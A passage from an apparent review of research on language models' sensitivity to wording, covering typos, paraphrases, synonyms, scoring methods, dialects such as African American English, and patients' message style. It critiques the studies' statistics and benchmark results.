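| Qwen3 8B | 78.50 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.71 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 | 4.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67 | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 | 5.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 |

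The paper's headline loss of "up to ~21%" matches a single result, padding for Llama 3.1 8B. Word-level changes affect the models more evenly, lowering every model's score by 6.5 to 9.4 points. Llama 3.1 8B has the largest word-level drop but the smallest error ratio, 1.17, because it already got more than half of the original questions wrong. Qwen3 32B has the highest ratio, 1.41. The newer Llama 3.3 70B lost slightly more to word-level changes than Llama 3.1 70B, and its better average comes from padding and augmentation.

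GPT-5 lost a similar amount of accuracy from four very different changes: 3.7 points from spaces around punctuation, which hardly affect any other model, 4.0 from a persona, 4.1 from an emotional phrase and 4.6 from a free paraphrase. Only padding left its accuracy about the same. This pattern suggests that something else in those runs lowered accuracy by about 4 points, perhaps a difference in settings or in how often the scoring program could read the reply. If so, typos themselves lowered GPT-5's accuracy by about 5 points instead of 9, which is close to the 4.3-point drop for Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison between the two closed models is uncertain in any case, because when Romanou and colleagues repeatedly resampled the six benchmarks, the 95 percent range for the word-level drop ran from 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5 and from 4.2 to 10.1 for Claude.

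Word-level changes reduced Llama 3.3 70B's score on the coding benchmark HumanEval from 47.6 to 1.8 percent because the model copied the broken words into its programs. One printed example, "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", has the right logic but can't run. Someone who pastes damaged code into a chatbot might well see this failure, but it is weak evidence of how the model copes with unusual prose.

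Applying two changes in succession lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy on MMLU by as much as 45 points, far more than either change did alone.

### When a typo changes the ranking

Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after every change. The order differed in 63 percent of cases, but a swap between two nearly tied models is enough to count. Rank correlation is more informative because it measures how similar two rankings are, from about 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. It averaged 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typos and between 0.84 and 0.89 for paraphrases, so these changes left the order mostly intact. Added quotation marks and line breaks, which a human reader would skip over, disturbed the order most, with averages of 0.67 and 0.63.

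### Separating hard questions from sensitive ones

A model that answers 56 percent of questions correctly across several wordings may always get some questions right and others wrong, or it may get the same question right or wrong depending on the wording. Romanou and colleagues separate these two cases by splitting the variance of the results.

Let *Y_ij* be 1 if the model answers item *i* correctly in wording *j*, and 0 otherwise. Let *p_i* be the share of wordings in which it gets item *i* right, and *p* its accuracy over all items and wordings. Any single result differs from the overall accuracy by

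Y_ij − p = (p_i − p) + (Y_ij − p_i)

The first bracket is the difference between this item and the average item, and the second is the difference between this wording and the item's own average. Now square both sides and average over all items and wordings. The product of the two brackets drops out, because the differences *Y_ij* − *p_i* add up to zero within each item. Since *Y_ij* can only be 0 or 1, the other terms simplify to

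p(1 − p) = mean of (p_i − p)² + mean of p_i(1 − p_i)

The left side is the total variance. On the right, the first term is item difficulty and the second is sensitivity to wording. An item that a model always gets right, or always gets wrong, adds nothing to the second term. Brittleness is the second term divided by the total.

Here is the calculation for four items in four wordings, with an overall accuracy of 0.5625:

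| Results in four wordings | p_i | (p_i − p)² | p_i(1 − p_i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | 1.00 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 0000 | 0.00 | 0.316 | 0 |
| 1100 | 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.250 |
| 1110 | 0.75 | 0.035 | 0.188 |
| Mean | 0.5625 | 0.137 | 0.109 |

The total variance is 0.137 + 0.109 = 0.246, and brittleness is 0.109 / 0.246 = 0.44, which means that wording accounts for 44 percent of the variation in this model's results.

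Because brittleness is the wording term's share of total variance, a strong model can score high on it with very few changed answers. Suppose a model answers 96 of 100 items correctly in all four wordings and misses each of the other four in one wording, for 4 errors in 400 attempts. Its wording term is 0.0075 and its total variance is 0.0099, so its brittleness is 0.76. A weaker model might get 50 items right in every wording, 40 wrong in every wording and 10 right in half of them. Its wording term is 0.025, more than three times as large, but its brittleness is only 0.10 because consistent failures make up most of its variance. The first model is still the better choice for someone who wants the same answer however they phrase a question.

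In *Brittlebench*, wording accounts for about half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two closed ones, whose total variance is lower. These shares can't be used to rank models with different accuracy. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that the shares also depend on the chosen changes, since harsher ones would raise them all. Their benchmark-level results have a similar problem. Wording accounts for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, which they attribute to saturation. Once many models are similarly competent on the content, differences in wording make up more of the remaining variance.

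Even the wording term is an upper bound, because the researchers ran each version of each item only once. Suppose a model has a 75% chance of answering an item correctly, whatever the wording. One run on each of four wordings could easily produce 1110, like the last item in the table, and the formula would attribute all the variation within that item to wording. Several runs per wording would allow a third term for variation between identical requests, which a single run leaves mixed into the wording term. Romanou and colleagues set Claude to pick the most probable word each time and treat the remaining randomness as negligible, but they note that any that remains in closed models is included in the brittleness score.

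### Reasoning before answering

Romanou and colleagues tested whether reasoning before answering helps a model cope with garbled questions. They compared Claude Opus 4.5 with and without chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They altered the questions with typos, deleted stopwords and extra spaces between words, and pooled the questions from all six benchmarks.

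| | Original accuracy (%) | Altered accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without written reasoning | 92.00 | 89.21 | 2.79 | 1.35 |
| With written reasoning | 93.02 | 90.64 | 2.38 | 1.34 |

Written reasoning made the drop 0.41 points, or about 15 percent, smaller. The paper gives 17 percent, the result of dividing by the smaller drop. The 0.41-point difference is statistically significant in a sample of this size, but the error ratio barely changed. Reasoning prevented about the same share of errors on clean and damaged questions, much as GPT-4 made half as many errors as GPT-3.5 on film reviews in every style.

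The paper suggests that reasoning helps only if the altered wording doesn't make the reasoning worse too. GPT-5 rated the reasoning on altered questions 2 to 3 points lower on a 100-point scale, and higher-rated reasoning more often led to a correct answer. The second finding is weak evidence because GPT-5's prompt included the correct answer. GPT-5 was told to ignore whether the model got the question right, but it may still have rated reasoning lower when it led to the wrong option.

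### Synonyms and sentence structure

Paraphrasing a question in *Brittlebench* may change both its vocabulary and its structure, while the other edits keep most of the vocabulary. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) changed vocabulary and structure separately, in two versions of each test. For the first, Llama 3.3 70B replaced words with synonyms. For the second, a grammar parser identified the parts of each sentence and which transformations applied, such as active to passive, and Llama then carried out one of them.

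Kostić and colleagues tested 23 models on MMLU, on SQuAD (where answers are exact quotes from a passage) and on AMEGA (open-ended clinical questions, scored out of 50). On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average, while changing the syntax lowered it by 1.64. They conclude that models rely more on surface patterns of words than on an abstract grasp of grammar.

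Their results also allow an unusually clean comparison of model generations, because OpenAI's small GPT-5 models have nearly the same base accuracy on MMLU as their GPT-4.1 counterparts. Accuracy drop and error ratio should therefore give the same ranking.

| Model | MMLU, original (%) | Synonym drop | Syntax drop | SQuAD, original (% exact match) | Synonym drop | AMEGA, original (of 50) | Synonym drop |
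|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.7 | 8.3 | 1.6 | 77.2 | 4.5 | 36.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 80.0 | 9.3 | 1.8 | 74.9 | 4.0 | 39.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 69.9 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 76.8 | 5.3 | 34.1 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.6 | 10.2 | 2.2 | 66.4 | 3.5 | 37.4 | 1.9 |

On MMLU, the newer model loses more in both pairs. With 15,858 questions, the 2.4-point gap between the nano models is unlikely to be due to chance, though the 1.0-point gap between the mini models could more easily be. On SQuAD, the newer models lose less, but they also start lower, especially GPT-5 nano. On AMEGA, they lose more but still score higher after the changes. With synonyms, GPT-5 mini scores 37.5 and GPT-4.1 mini 35.7. The GPT-5 models also have adjustable reasoning effort, and the paper doesn't report the setting used. These results don't show that the newer generation is more robust to changes in wording,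 and on MMLU it looks slightly less robust.

### "Hierarchy of needs" and "ladder of necessities"

The value of the synonym results depends on the quality of the synonyms, and the paper's own example casts doubt on that quality. In the original question, Abraham Maslow thought some motives more imperative to survival than others, and the model must choose the approach that expresses this. The rewrite replaces the correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", with "Ladder of necessities". Among the wrong options, it replaces "Expectancy-value" with "Anticipation-benefit" and "Goal-setting" with "Objective-establishing".

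Despite instructions to keep technical terms, Llama changed the names of two theories in this example. It replaced Maslow's "hierarchy of needs" with "ladder of necessities", which is close in meaning but is not a name anyone uses for the theory. A psychology student would probably still find the right option by working backwards. "Anticipation-benefit" is worse, since a student who knows expectancy-value theory well might not recognise it. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives a more general example of how substitutions depend on context. "Bank" can become "financial institute" in a sentence about a deposit, but not in one about a boat tied up on the bank.

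The syntactic version of the same question keeps "Hierarchy of needs", so the gap between 7.72 and 1.64 points may partly reflect damaged terminology. The SQuAD results support this explanation. For that benchmark, Kostić and colleagues had Llama leave the answer in the passage untouched, and the gap nearly closed. Synonyms lowered the word-overlap score by 3.38 points and syntactic changes lowered it by 2.72.

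Damaged questions should lower all models' accuracy in a predictable way. Suppose that synonyms make a fraction *d* of the MMLU questions impossible to answer, so that models can only guess among four options. A model with base accuracy *a* then loses

d × (a − 25) points

With *d* = 0.17, the formula predicts that a model scoring 80 percent will lose 9.4 points. Mistral Large scored 80.0 and lost 9.4. Gemma 3 4B, at 57.2, should lose 5.5 and lost 5.7. Gemma 3 1B, at 38.8, should lose 2.3 and lost 2.7. The formula fits other models less closely, but it captures the main pattern, including the smaller drops among the smallest models. Those models started near or below chance, so they had little accuracy to lose. The eleven models that scored above 75 percent all lost between 8.3 and 9.7 points. Kostić and colleagues instead present the pattern as a finding about scale. They report a correlation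 of 0.84 between model size and the drop on MMLU and conclude that larger models are less robust on that test.

A good fit could mean that the questions are damaged, but it could also mean that the questions are fair and the new words were about equally hard for every model. To tell the difference, people would have to answer the reworded questions, and Kostić and colleagues report no such check.

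This problem affects the comparison between generations less than it affects the averages, because both models in a pair were given the same questions. The formula predicts a loss of 7.6 points for each nano model. GPT-4.1 nano lost 7.8 points, so shared damage could account for nearly all of its loss, but GPT-5 nano lost 10.2.

Model rankings on MMLU hardly changed. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation on which 1 means the same order, was 0.98 with synonyms and 0.99 with new syntax. On SQuAD and AMEGA, it was between 0.87 and 0.93. The paper's warning about brittle leaderboards therefore applies least to MMLU, even though scores fell most on that benchmark.

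### Full paraphrases, and why they may help

A paraphrase can change both vocabulary and structure, so it might do the most harm. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) reports substantial losses in accuracy. The test was small, with about 300 questions from each of the two parts of ARC, Easy and Challenge. Two open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, each answered questions that the other had paraphrased, with the answer options unchanged.

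Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 percentage points. On ARC-Easy, Mistral had the largest drop, from 84 to 74 percent, while Qwen fell from 90 to 84 percent. Both models' error rates rose by a factor of about 1.6, so Qwen's smaller drop doesn't show that it is more robust. With 300 questions, each drop is uncertain by roughly 4 points in either direction.

The automatic checks required a paraphrase to differ from the original and to be at least 60 percent as long, but did not test whether it kept the same meaning. Navarro Carranza read some of the paraphrases and found information added or left out. He mentions memorised test questions as another possible cause of the gap, but did not check whether the models had been trained on them.

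Romanou and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no loss from paraphrases in most models. Synonym paraphrases lowered Llama 3.3 70B's scores by an average of 0.8 points across their six benchmarks, while Kostić and colleagues' synonyms lowered the same model's MMLU score by 9.3 points. The tests differ in several ways, but the rewriting is an obvious possible cause of the gap. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions, and three people rated the results on a five-point scale. About 98 percent of the ratings were 4 or 5.

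Paraphrases even raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, by 1.8 to 3.2 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model may make a question easier by rewording it. When GPT-4o rewrites a clumsy or old-fashioned question, it tends to choose common words and standard constructions. Other models may handle the new version better because they learned from similar writing and because the rewrite has removed an ambiguity. People who rephrase a question, by contrast, use their own vocabulary, leave things out and make mistakes. A model that loses little accuracy on GPT-4o's paraphrases may therefore still have trouble with the range of ways in which people ask questions.

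This explanation is plausible but unproven, and two results count against a simple version of it. GPT-5 lost 4.6 to 5.7 points on paraphrases by GPT-4o, an earlier model from the same company, though it lost nearly as much from most other changes. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the synonym versions for Kostić and colleagues but did no better on them than other models of similar accuracy.

A paraphrase can also help by adding information that the original lacked. In *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) tested 26 types of paraphrase with five open-weight models on 120 tasks. They paraphrased the instructions, such as a request to label the emotion in a post, but not the test items. The median gain was 1.16 percent and the median loss was 0.87 percent. Changes to vocabulary (1.26 percent) and syntax (1.19 percent) produced the largest gains.

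One successful change turned "Determine how people feel about this text" into "Determine whether the sentiment expressed is positive, negative, or neutral". The second instruction lists the permitted answers, so it is better as well as different in style. No type of paraphrase helped consistently across tasks, and the same type could help one model and harm another. For example, morphological changes, such as changes to word forms, improved the summaries of Command R+, the largest of the five models, by 23.6 percent but worsened those of Llama 3 8B by 16.4 percent.

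Wahle and colleagues also checked whether the paraphrased instructions that improved results were more similar to training text than the originals. They searched FineWeb, a web corpus of 350 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), for the nearest match to each instruction, and found no evidence of this. The result somewhat weakens the case that these paraphrases worked because their wording was more familiar to the models, but FineWeb is only a stand-in for the models' training data, and the test covered instructions, not questions.

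### Rigid scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of models' apparent sensitivity to wording comes from scoring methods that fail to recognise correct answers. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, each in twelve templates with different instructions and option labels.

On multiple-choice tests, researchers often compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the options and count the highest as its answer, instead of having it write a reply. This takes little compute, but it can be inaccurate when the template changes. For example, one template asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction begins with "I", so the probability of a bare "B" at that point may be a poor indicator of which option it would choose.

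Hua and colleagues scored the models this way, then had Gemini 2.0 Flash read the full replies and judge whether they matched the correct answer. For Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, accuracy under the first method ranged from 25 to 90 percent depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With Gemini as the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The average rank correlation between templates for four open-weight models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The judge agreed closely with three students who read a sample of the replies. On MATH, a rule-based program that recognises equivalent formulas gave results about as stable as the judge's.

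Hua and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 2 7B, released in 2023, and the standard deviation of its scores fell from 14.1 points under rigid scoring to 1.8 when a judge read the replies. Rigid scoring can therefore make an old model look far more sensitive than it is, and a newer model can seem to have improved only because its testers used a better scoring method.

Some low scores in *Brittlebench* seem to come from answers in the wrong format. The program that scored the multiple-choice tests accepted only an option letter inside a special answer tag. With worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7 percent when quotation marks surrounded the text, and 16.2 percent with a persona. Most of these questions have four or five options, so random guessing should score 20 to 25 percent. A model that scores well below that has probably often failed to give its answer in the required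 form. Formatting failures could also explain why padding lowered Qwen3 32B's score on GSM8K from 65 to 20 percent, which Romanou and colleagues interpret as unstable reasoning.

Rigid scoring explains less of the loss from synonyms on MMLU than of the loss Hua and colleagues found when they changed the text around a question. Kostić and colleagues changed the question and its options, and rigid scoring could turn that into a loss only if synonyms made models reply in a different format. There is no obvious reason why they would. Scoring probably matters more on SQuAD, where a correct answer can take several forms. With synonyms, GPT-5 mini lost 4.0 points there by exact match, but 1.6 by a measure that gives credit for similar meaning.

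Better scoring doesn't remove all the instability. When the students judged the replies, only 73 percent of questions got the same verdict, right or wrong, under all twelve templates. On GPQA, only 52 percent did. Average accuracy still stayed nearly constant across templates, because gains on some questions largely cancelled out losses on others.

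## Dialects and the way real users write

Language models paraphrase benchmark questions in polished standard English, which is not how everyone writes. Someone who grew up speaking a dialect may use its grammar in every message. Anyone can make a typo, but lower accuracy on a dialect affects the same people every time, and they can avoid it only by switching to another variety of English.

Most of the English studies concern African American English, which some researchers call African American Vernacular English. It has its own grammatical rules. For example, speakers use "be" to mark a habit, as in "he be walking to school", and can leave out "is", as in "she fun". Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, put the number of speakers at around 33 million.

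### Rules, language models, native speakers and recordings

The easiest way to make a dialect test is with a program that applies grammatical rules. Multi-VALUE, the usual choice, can turn "She is always studying" into "She always be studying". Researchers can apply one rule at a time and convert thousands of questions without changing the facts. However, the program reproduces a dialect's grammar better than its turns of phrase. It is also designed to overuse rare constructions to make the test harder, so it may produce sentences that no speaker would write.

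A language model can produce more fluent dialect, but it may also exaggerate the dialect or change the meaning. One earlier converter tended to respell "that" as "dat", which imitates pronunciation but does not reliably reflect how people write.

Native speakers use expressions that the rules don't cover. One speaker hired by Lin and colleagues wrote "wrap it up" where the standard question asked for an answer to be encoded. Hiring speakers to rewrite questions is expensive, and each rewrite reflects one person's habits. It can also make a question vaguer or clearer in ways unrelated to dialect.

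Recorded conversation is the most authentic material, but it has no matching standard version and usually no correct answer. Researchers can test whether a model recognises the dialect or examine how it replies, but they can't calculate how much the dialect lowers its accuracy.

### Six dialects by rule

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used Multi-VALUE to convert questions from three benchmarks into six varieties of English, leaving the answer options and supporting passages in standard English. They started with 9,427 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, 11,679 science questions from SciQ and 14,042 questions from MMLU. They tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini, one model from each family, so their results can't show whether newer generations do better.

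The paper emphasises results on questions that a model had already answered correctly in standard English. On these questions, it reports accuracy drops of 5 to 16 points on BoolQ and 7 to 20 on MMLU for Singaporean and African American English, although its table includes some slightly larger drops. The drops are much smaller across all the altered questions. Each cell in the table below gives the drop on all altered questions, then the drop on those the model had answered correctly in standard English.

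| Benchmark and dialect | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, African American | 3.6 / 14.1 | 2.8 / 8.1 | 1.9 / 5.0 |
| BoolQ, Singaporean | 4.8 / 16.7 | 5.6 / 11.8 | 3.1 / 7.7 |
| SciQ, African American | 1.0 / 1.8 | 0.5 / 0.9 | 0.7 / 1.2 |
| SciQ, Singaporean | 2.6 / 3.6 | 1.9 / 2.0 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| MMLU, African American | −0.1 / 15.6 | 1.8 / 7.7 | 2.3 / 7.7 |
| MMLU, Singaporean | 0.0 / 21.6 | 2.8 / 10.1 | 2.8 / 11.2 |

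The difference is clearest in Gemma 2B's MMLU results. The model's overall accuracy did not change with African American English, but the other calculation showed a drop of 15.6 points.

### Why a correct first answer inflates the drop

Suppose a model always answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and has a 60 percent chance of getting each of the others right. On a first run, it answers about 80 correctly, made up of those 50 and about 30 of the others. If a tester then repeats only those 80 questions, in exactly the same words, the model gets the 50 right again but only about 18 of the other 30. Its measured accuracy falls from 100 to 85 percent, even though the style hasn't changed. Its true accuracy is still about 80 percent, because it would also get about 12 of the 20 discarded questions right on the second run.

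More generally, let *p_i* be the chance that the model answers question *i* correctly, whatever the wording. The expected drop on questions it got right the first time is

1 − mean(p_i²) / mean(p_i) = mean(p_i(1 − p_i)) / mean(p_i)

The drop is zero only if, for every question, the model is either always right or always wrong. It grows with the number of questions the model gets right only some of the time.

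The same thing happens even if a model always gives the same reply to an identical prompt. When two options are nearly tied, any small change of wording can change the model's answer, including a change from one standard phrasing to another. Because the sample no longer includes the questions the model first got wrong, these changes can only turn correct answers into wrong ones.

Gemma 2B got 34.1 percent of MMLU right in standard English, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. In the dialect, it lost 15.6 percent of those correct answers, or about 5.3 points of the whole test. Its overall accuracy didn't fall, so it must have gained about as many correct answers as it lost. By the same calculation, GPT-4o mini lost about 5.5 points and gained 3.2. The dialect therefore lowered its accuracy by about 2.3 points, less than half the loss found by counting only the questions it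 had answered correctly in standard English.

Pan and colleagues focus on these questions because a model could answer them in standard English but failed in dialect. This focus is reasonable, but it needs a control. Researchers could choose the questions from one standard English run, then compare the model's results on a second, neutrally reworded standard version with its results on the dialect version. Only the difference between those two results would be due to dialect.

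The figures for all altered questions are also flawed, because the standard score they are compared with includes questions that were not altered. For Chicano English on MMLU, the program altered 6,772 questions, but the standard score covers 11,672. The altered questions may be harder. GPT-4o mini loses 6.1 points on all altered questions and 4.8 on those it first answered correctly. This would be impossible if both versions had the same questions, because gains on questions it first got wrong can only reduce the first figure. The mismatch matters little for African American and Singaporean English, where nearly every question was altered.

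Pan and colleagues also tested individual rules. Replacing "you" with "y'all", using "it" where standard English has "there", and dropping "is" before a noun each accounted for at least 45 percent of the total drop on the questions it affected. These results also come from questions first answered correctly, so any rewording would probably have caused part of each rule's apparent effect.

### Conversion by a language model

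Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) report much larger losses on MMLU in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*. They prompted a language model to apply eleven grammatical features of African American English and to avoid phonetic spelling. They then gave seven models 2,850 MMLU questions and 1,333 logic questions from BIG-Bench Hard, asking for written reasoning before each answer.

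| Model | STEM | Social science | Humanities | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.2 → 57.4 | 70.8 → 62.8 | 66.3 → 58.7 | 42.5 → 40.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 82.1 → 74.5 | 85.3 → 71.1 | 80.4 → 68.7 | 63.8 → 62.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1 → 54.4 | 67.1 → 54.8 | 65.2 → 50.6 | 41.3 → 38.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68.2 → 59.2 | 76.6 → 61.3 | 67.0 → 56.6 | 46.6 → 40.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.4 → 43.6 | 57.5 → 51.1 | 53.2 → 48.9 | 46.6 → 39.9 |

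Across all seven models, accuracy fell by an average of 11 points in social science, 10 in the humanities, 7 in STEM and 4 in logic. Mistral 7B lost about 5 points on MMLU in this study, compared with 1.8 when Pan and colleagues used rules to convert the text. The prompts and scoring also differed, but the conversion method alone could plausibly change the size of a "dialect" effect by a factor of two or three.

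It is unclear which conversion gives the better estimate. Speakers of African American English rated the realism of the model's output at 7.97 out of 10, but they judged sentences that GPT-4 had written for the purpose, not exam questions. To check that the meaning survived, Zhou and colleagues converted the questions back into standard English and report 93.7 percent equivalence. If that means that 6.3 percent of the questions lost their meaning, and models could only guess at those, GPT-4 Turbo would lose about 3.6 points for that reason alone, about a third of its average drop of 11 points on MMLU.

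GPT-4 Turbo, the newer OpenAI model, lost more accuracy than GPT-3.5 Turbo in all three MMLU categories. Its average error rate rose by a factor of 1.6, compared with 1.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it was still far more accurate in both varieties.

The models' explanations were also easier to read when the question was in dialect, by 5 to 11 points on a standard readability scale from 0 to 100. Zhou and colleagues regard this as possible bias. The models might also be adapting to an informal question, and readability scores can't distinguish the two.

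### Questions rewritten by speakers

For their benchmark ReDial, Lin and colleagues hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 questions on programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Other speakers checked that the rewrites sounded natural. People who don't speak the dialect checked that the rewrites kept the original numbers and conditions, and GPT-4o flagged further cases for manual review.

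Nearly every model lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy when people rewrote the questions in dialect. Lin and colleagues also added dialect grammar to the standard questions by rule, and even the heaviest version reduced accuracy less than the human rewrites did. Rule-based tests may therefore underestimate the loss that dialect speakers experience. They also added typos until the text was as hard for a model to predict as the dialect version, and larger models still did worse on the dialect than on the typos.

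Some failures look like misunderstandings. Given "you gon' write a python function, python_function", GPT-4o read the last word as part of a general statement, not as the function's required name. But Lin and colleagues did not have people rewrite the questions in their own standard English, so their results can't separate the effect of dialect from the effect of human rewording. They also did not report how well speakers of the dialect could solve the rewritten questions.

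Asking a model to translate the question into standard English before answering raised accuracy, but accuracy was still lower than on the original standard English questions. It also made the replies longer, so dialect speakers would pay more than standard English speakers for less accurate answers.

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.5 on ReDial

ReDial has the longest comparison of model generations in this area, because *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and other newer models. The table shows results with written reasoning. OpenAI's o1 reasons before it answers, even when the prompt doesn't ask it to.

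| Study | Model | Standard (%) | African American English (%) | Drop (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.7 | 41.6 | 10.1 | 1.2 |
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-4 | 70.6 | 59.0 | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-4o | 82.6 | 78.4 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Lin and colleagues | o1-preview | 89.2 | 86.6 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Lin and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9 | 71.1 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
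| Yang | Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7 | 69.3 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Yang | GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1 | 86.7 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Yang | GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 3.1 | 1.3 |

The drop in accuracy shrank from about 10 points to about 3 as newer models made fewer mistakes in both varieties. But dialect still raises their error rate by 20 to 35 percent, no less than it did for older models. Most of the shrinkage came between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the drop hardly changed from o1-preview in 2024 to GPT-5.5. With about 1,200 questions, a drop of this size is uncertain by roughly plus or minus 2 points, so the differences among the best models mean little.

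The two versions of ReDial also differ. Yang corrected faulty questions, reworded instructions and required answers to planning questions to be expressed in seconds, which made those questions harder. Llama 3.1 70B, which both studies tested, had about the same drop in score in each, so the changes probably didn't affect the overall drop much. They may still have affected GPT-5.5 differently.

The generations ranked differently when the models were not asked to reason in writing. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 7.2 points, GPT-4 lost 6.7 and GPT-4o lost 11.6. Planning questions accounted for about 113 of the 141 correct answers GPT-4o lost, as its accuracy on them fell from 78 to 31 percent. When GPT-4o was asked to reason in writing, its accuracy on planning questions fell only from 76 to 66 percent.

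One possible explanation is that GPT-4o tended to work through the standard planning questions unprompted but answered the dialect versions without working through them. These questions are very hard without intermediate steps. In Yang's version, GPT-5.5 solved 96 percent of the standard ones with written reasoning and 17 percent without. If this explanation is right, the dialect affected how GPT-4o replied more than what it understood. Comparing the lengths of its replies to the two versions would be a simple test.

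Written reasoning doesn't reliably narrow the gap in other models. In Yang's results, it reduced the drop for four of the eight models, including both GPT-5.5 models, and increased it for the other four.

Yang also examined whether the accuracy gap comes from tokenization, the splitting of text into the pieces a model processes. Texts in African American English averaged 0.07 more pieces per word than standard versions. Yang then made nine open-weight models process the questions one character at a time instead of in the usual pieces. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four. The way a question is split therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause, although tokenization may have affected what the models learned in training.

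### Authentic conversation from CORAAL

*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) used recorded interviews instead of rewritten text. The interviews came from a public collection, the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL). People often shift towards standard English with strangers, so the researchers kept only interviews by an African American interviewer who was close to the speaker. They sampled 100 passages from these.

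The first task was to detect five grammatical features, such as the habitual "be". It was scored by F1, which is 1 only if a model finds every instance and raises no false alarms. With the same fixed instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.84 with reasoning on and 0.62 with it off, and GPT-4.1 mini also scored 0.62. All three setups found nearly all the real instances, but about half of the features reported without reasoning were false alarms, compared with a quarter for Gemini with reasoning.

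In the second task, the models wrote the next turn of each conversation 50 times. At least one of the five features appeared in 5.0 percent of Gemini's turns with reasoning, 7.1 percent of its turns without reasoning, and 7.5 percent of GPT-4.1 mini's turns. The speakers used at least one in 14 percent of their turns, though that figure comes from only 100 turns. Reasoning made Gemini much better at recognising the dialect but, if anything, less likely to write in it.

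*DiaLLM* (2026), a study of adapting models to English dialects, found that further pre-training and fine-tuning largely determined benchmark scores. Alignment, the later training towards preferred responses, barely affected scores but visibly changed how the models wrote.

Neither CORAAL task measures whether dialect speakers get correct answers. A single linguist labelled the features, with no help from speakers of the dialect. Comparing Gemini with and without reasoning is useful because the model is otherwise the same, but the study covers only one generation of models from each company.

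When the input is spoken, a model must also recognise the sounds. Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, divided performance on Japanese dialects by performance on standard Japanese. Speech models with high ratios tended to be built on text models that also had high ratios, so some of the difficulty evidently comes from the language model itself.

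### Patients' messages

People who write to a doctor may sound anxious, use emphatic language or make typing errors. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues tested whether this affects models' medical advice. They altered the text of 147 health questions from Reddit and 61 constructed cancer cases, each of which paired a patient summary written by GPT-4 with a patient's question. They then asked GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med whether the patient should manage at home, visit a clinic or receive resources such as a test.

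Advice on managing at home changed most. Averaged over the four models, the rate of changed recommendations rose by 12.9 points with colourful language, 9.8 with uncertain language, 7.0 with typos and 6.4 with extra spaces. Mistaken advice to stay at home also rose, by 5.9 points with colourful language and 1.8 with typos.

The results for typos and spaces are easier to interpret than those for tone. Llama 3 8B rewrote messages to make them colourful or uncertain, adding exclamations, intensifiers or hedges. Words like "very" and "maybe" can carry medical information, because a patient who has very bad pain or is unsure about a symptom may need different care. Some changes in advice could therefore be justified.

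To compare models with people, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 36 medical students answer the same three questions about similar messages for *The MedPerturb Dataset*, never showing one student two versions of the same case. They conclude that models are more sensitive to tone than people are. Their measure, mutual information, is high when the answer to the original message predicts the answer to the altered one.

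That measure favours the students, because the models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests or other resources. A model that recommends tests in 98 percent of cases can score at most about 0.10, even if its answers never change, while someone who recommends them in half of cases can reach 0.69. A low score may therefore reflect uniform advice instead of unstable advice. It would be fairer to count how often each group changed its answer and compare that with how often it disagreed over identical messages.

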